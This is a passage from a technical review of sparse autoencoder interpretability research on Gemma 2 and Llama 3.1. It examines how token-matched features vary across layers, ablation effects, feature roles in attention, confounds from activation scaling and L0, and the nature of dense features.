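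In Gemma 2, the share of features that pass is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. The average over all layers is 24% in the 2B model and 26% in the 9B model. Llama 3.1 8B has a different pattern:

- By output match, almost no features pass in the first layers, but more than half do in the last.
- By input match, the share is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model.

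The difference probably comes from how the models represent tokens. Gemma uses the same token vectors for input and output, so eₜ and uₜ are identical. Its SAEs also have closely aligned encoder and decoder directions, so the two matches measure nearly the same thing. Llama uses separate vectors, so the test can distinguish early features that recognise tokens from late features that predict them. The high shares in Gemma's early and late layers may therefore reflect these two different roles.

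The exact shares depend on the cut-offs. Making all three requirements stricter reduced the average for Gemma 2 9B from about 50% to 10%, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same. The low share in the middle layers doesn't show that features there are meaningless. "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" belong together but have little spelling in common, so a feature that promotes them could easily fail. The output match also measures only a feature's direct effect, and an early feature can influence the output through all the layers that follow.

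### Checking the weights by removing features

Liu and Deng tested their predictions by setting features to zero. At each of 16 combinations of model and layer, they took up to 100 features that had passed and ran the model on the text that most strongly activated each one. They measured how much zeroing each feature changed the model's score for that feature's best-matching token.

In Gemma 2 9B, the median change was 1.4 at layer 5 and about 0.8 to 1.2 between layers 10 and 25. It then rose to 2.1 at layer 30, 3.5 at layer 35 and 7.1 at layer 40. A change of 0.8 alters a token's odds by a factor of about 2, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of more than 1,000. The direct effects also tended to grow with depth in the second half of Llama's layers.

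For comparison, Liu and Deng removed features of similar size that were active on the same token but had failed the test, which changed the score by only 0.02 to 0.13. This comparison favours the features that passed, because it measures both groups on a token chosen to match the passing feature. But the passing features also had much larger effects on the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, which is a fairer test.

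### Attention and the middle layers

Some features that aren't tied to particular tokens may influence where the model looks for information. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each available token, and turns the resulting scores into shares of attention that add up to one. For two features i and j, Liu and Deng estimate the score as

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ) / √m

where qᵢ is what feature i contributes to the query in the next layer, kⱼ is what feature j contributes to the key, and m is the number of dimensions in the head.

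Liu and Deng averaged these scores over all the keys for each query and found that the averages in Gemma were highest in the middle layers. In Llama the averages were almost all negative, but their magnitude also peaked in the middle layers. They conclude that features take part in attention most in the middle layers.

This evidence is weak, because adding the same amount to every score for a query doesn't change how the head divides its attention, and the average over keys is such an amount. A large average, positive or negative, therefore doesn't mean that the features have more influence on attention.

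Their other results are stronger. At every depth, they found features that, as queries, would direct more than 95% of a head's attention to ten other features. Removing such a feature typically changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. These features have a clear role in the model's computation, even if the text that activates them seems to have no theme.

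In Gemma 2, the number of such specialised features rose and fell every two layers, probably because the model alternates between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it. Neighbouring layers can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to depth. The five layers that Liu and colleagues compared are all even-numbered, which avoids this problem, but layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B include both kinds.

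### Other differences between layers

Differences in the SAEs or in the size of the activations can also affect comparisons between layers. Lieberum and colleagues found that activation size varied by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. They rescaled the activations to a common average size before training, because otherwise the same sparsity penalty would have a very different effect at each layer.

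Using a single scaling factor per layer does not remove differences in activation size between tokens. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that activations at the first positions in a text were more than ten times as large as the others, except at the first and last layers, so they rescaled every activation to length one. Studies that use one factor per layer may weight these early tokens differently from studies that rescale each token.

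Lieberum and colleagues set the strength of the sparsity penalty rather than L0 itself, so two of their SAEs with equal widths can have different L0s at different layers. Liu and colleagues compared five of these SAEs. Each had about 16,000 features and was trained on 4 billion tokens, but their L0s may have differed.

Matching L0 exactly would not make the comparison completely fair either. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, the best L0 was higher in the second half of Gemma 2 2B than in the first, so a fixed L0 could suit one depth better than another. SAEs of the same width can also have very different numbers of live features, as in those trained on attention outputs or on the early layers of some protein models. A fair test would train SAEs with several widths and L0s at every layer and compare the best result from each layer.

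### Dense features

Dense features, defined here as those active on more than 10% of tokens, conflict with the idea that each feature represents a rare concept. Their explanations tend to be vague.

The activation rates of all the features in an SAE add up to its L0, which limits how many can be dense, meaning active on more than 10% of tokens. With an L0 of 50, fewer than 500 features can be dense. That is less than about 1.5% of a dictionary with about 33,000 features and 0.4% of one with about 131,000. He et al. aimed to keep dense features below 2%, but with their L0 of 50, SAEs of either width could not have exceeded that limit.

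Even a few dense features can account for much of an SAE's activity. In SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, fewer than 0.06% of features, or at most about 80, were dense. If there were 80, at least 8 of them would be active on an average token. Lieberum and colleagues also found that a small cluster of features that were active extremely often remained at layer 20 of that model as they widened the dictionary.

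Some dense features are probably artefacts. For example, Simon and colleagues found some that reconstruct the mean of activations that are not centred on zero. This mean varies between layers, so the number of these features should vary too, and centring the activations should remove them.

The cluster of very frequent features also depends on the SAE's design. Lieberum and colleagues note that it appears in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs but not in Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature activates and how strongly. The cluster is therefore not an inevitable result of the language model's activations. However, Gated SAEs had more features active on 1–10% of tokens, so they may have divided the same information among several less frequent features. They also reconstructed activations less accurately than JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0.

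Other dense features may represent something real. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text, or the model's confidence about the next token, would have to activate often because this information matters nearly everywhere. The usual interpretability tests work poorly for such features because they need passages where the feature is inactive. If a feature had an independent 10% chance of activating on each token, it would activate at least once in about 97% of 32-token passages. Real activations cluster, so the true share is lower, but there would still be few inactive passages.

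McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on features that activate very often when they trained Gemma Scope 2. JumpReLU makes this possible because the method that estimates how a threshold affects L0 can also estimate how it affects a single feature's activation rate. With a strong penalty, no feature was active on more than 10% of tokens in a sample of 50,000 text sequences.

The penalty removes dense features by definition, but the information they carried may remain in the dictionary. An SAE could replace a feature active on 40% of tokens with five similar ones, each active on 8%. These would not count as dense, but they might be no clearer than the original. Researchers could test whether the penalty removes noise or useful information by training SAEs with and without it at the same layer and L0, then comparing how much each SAE's reconstructions harm the model's predictions.
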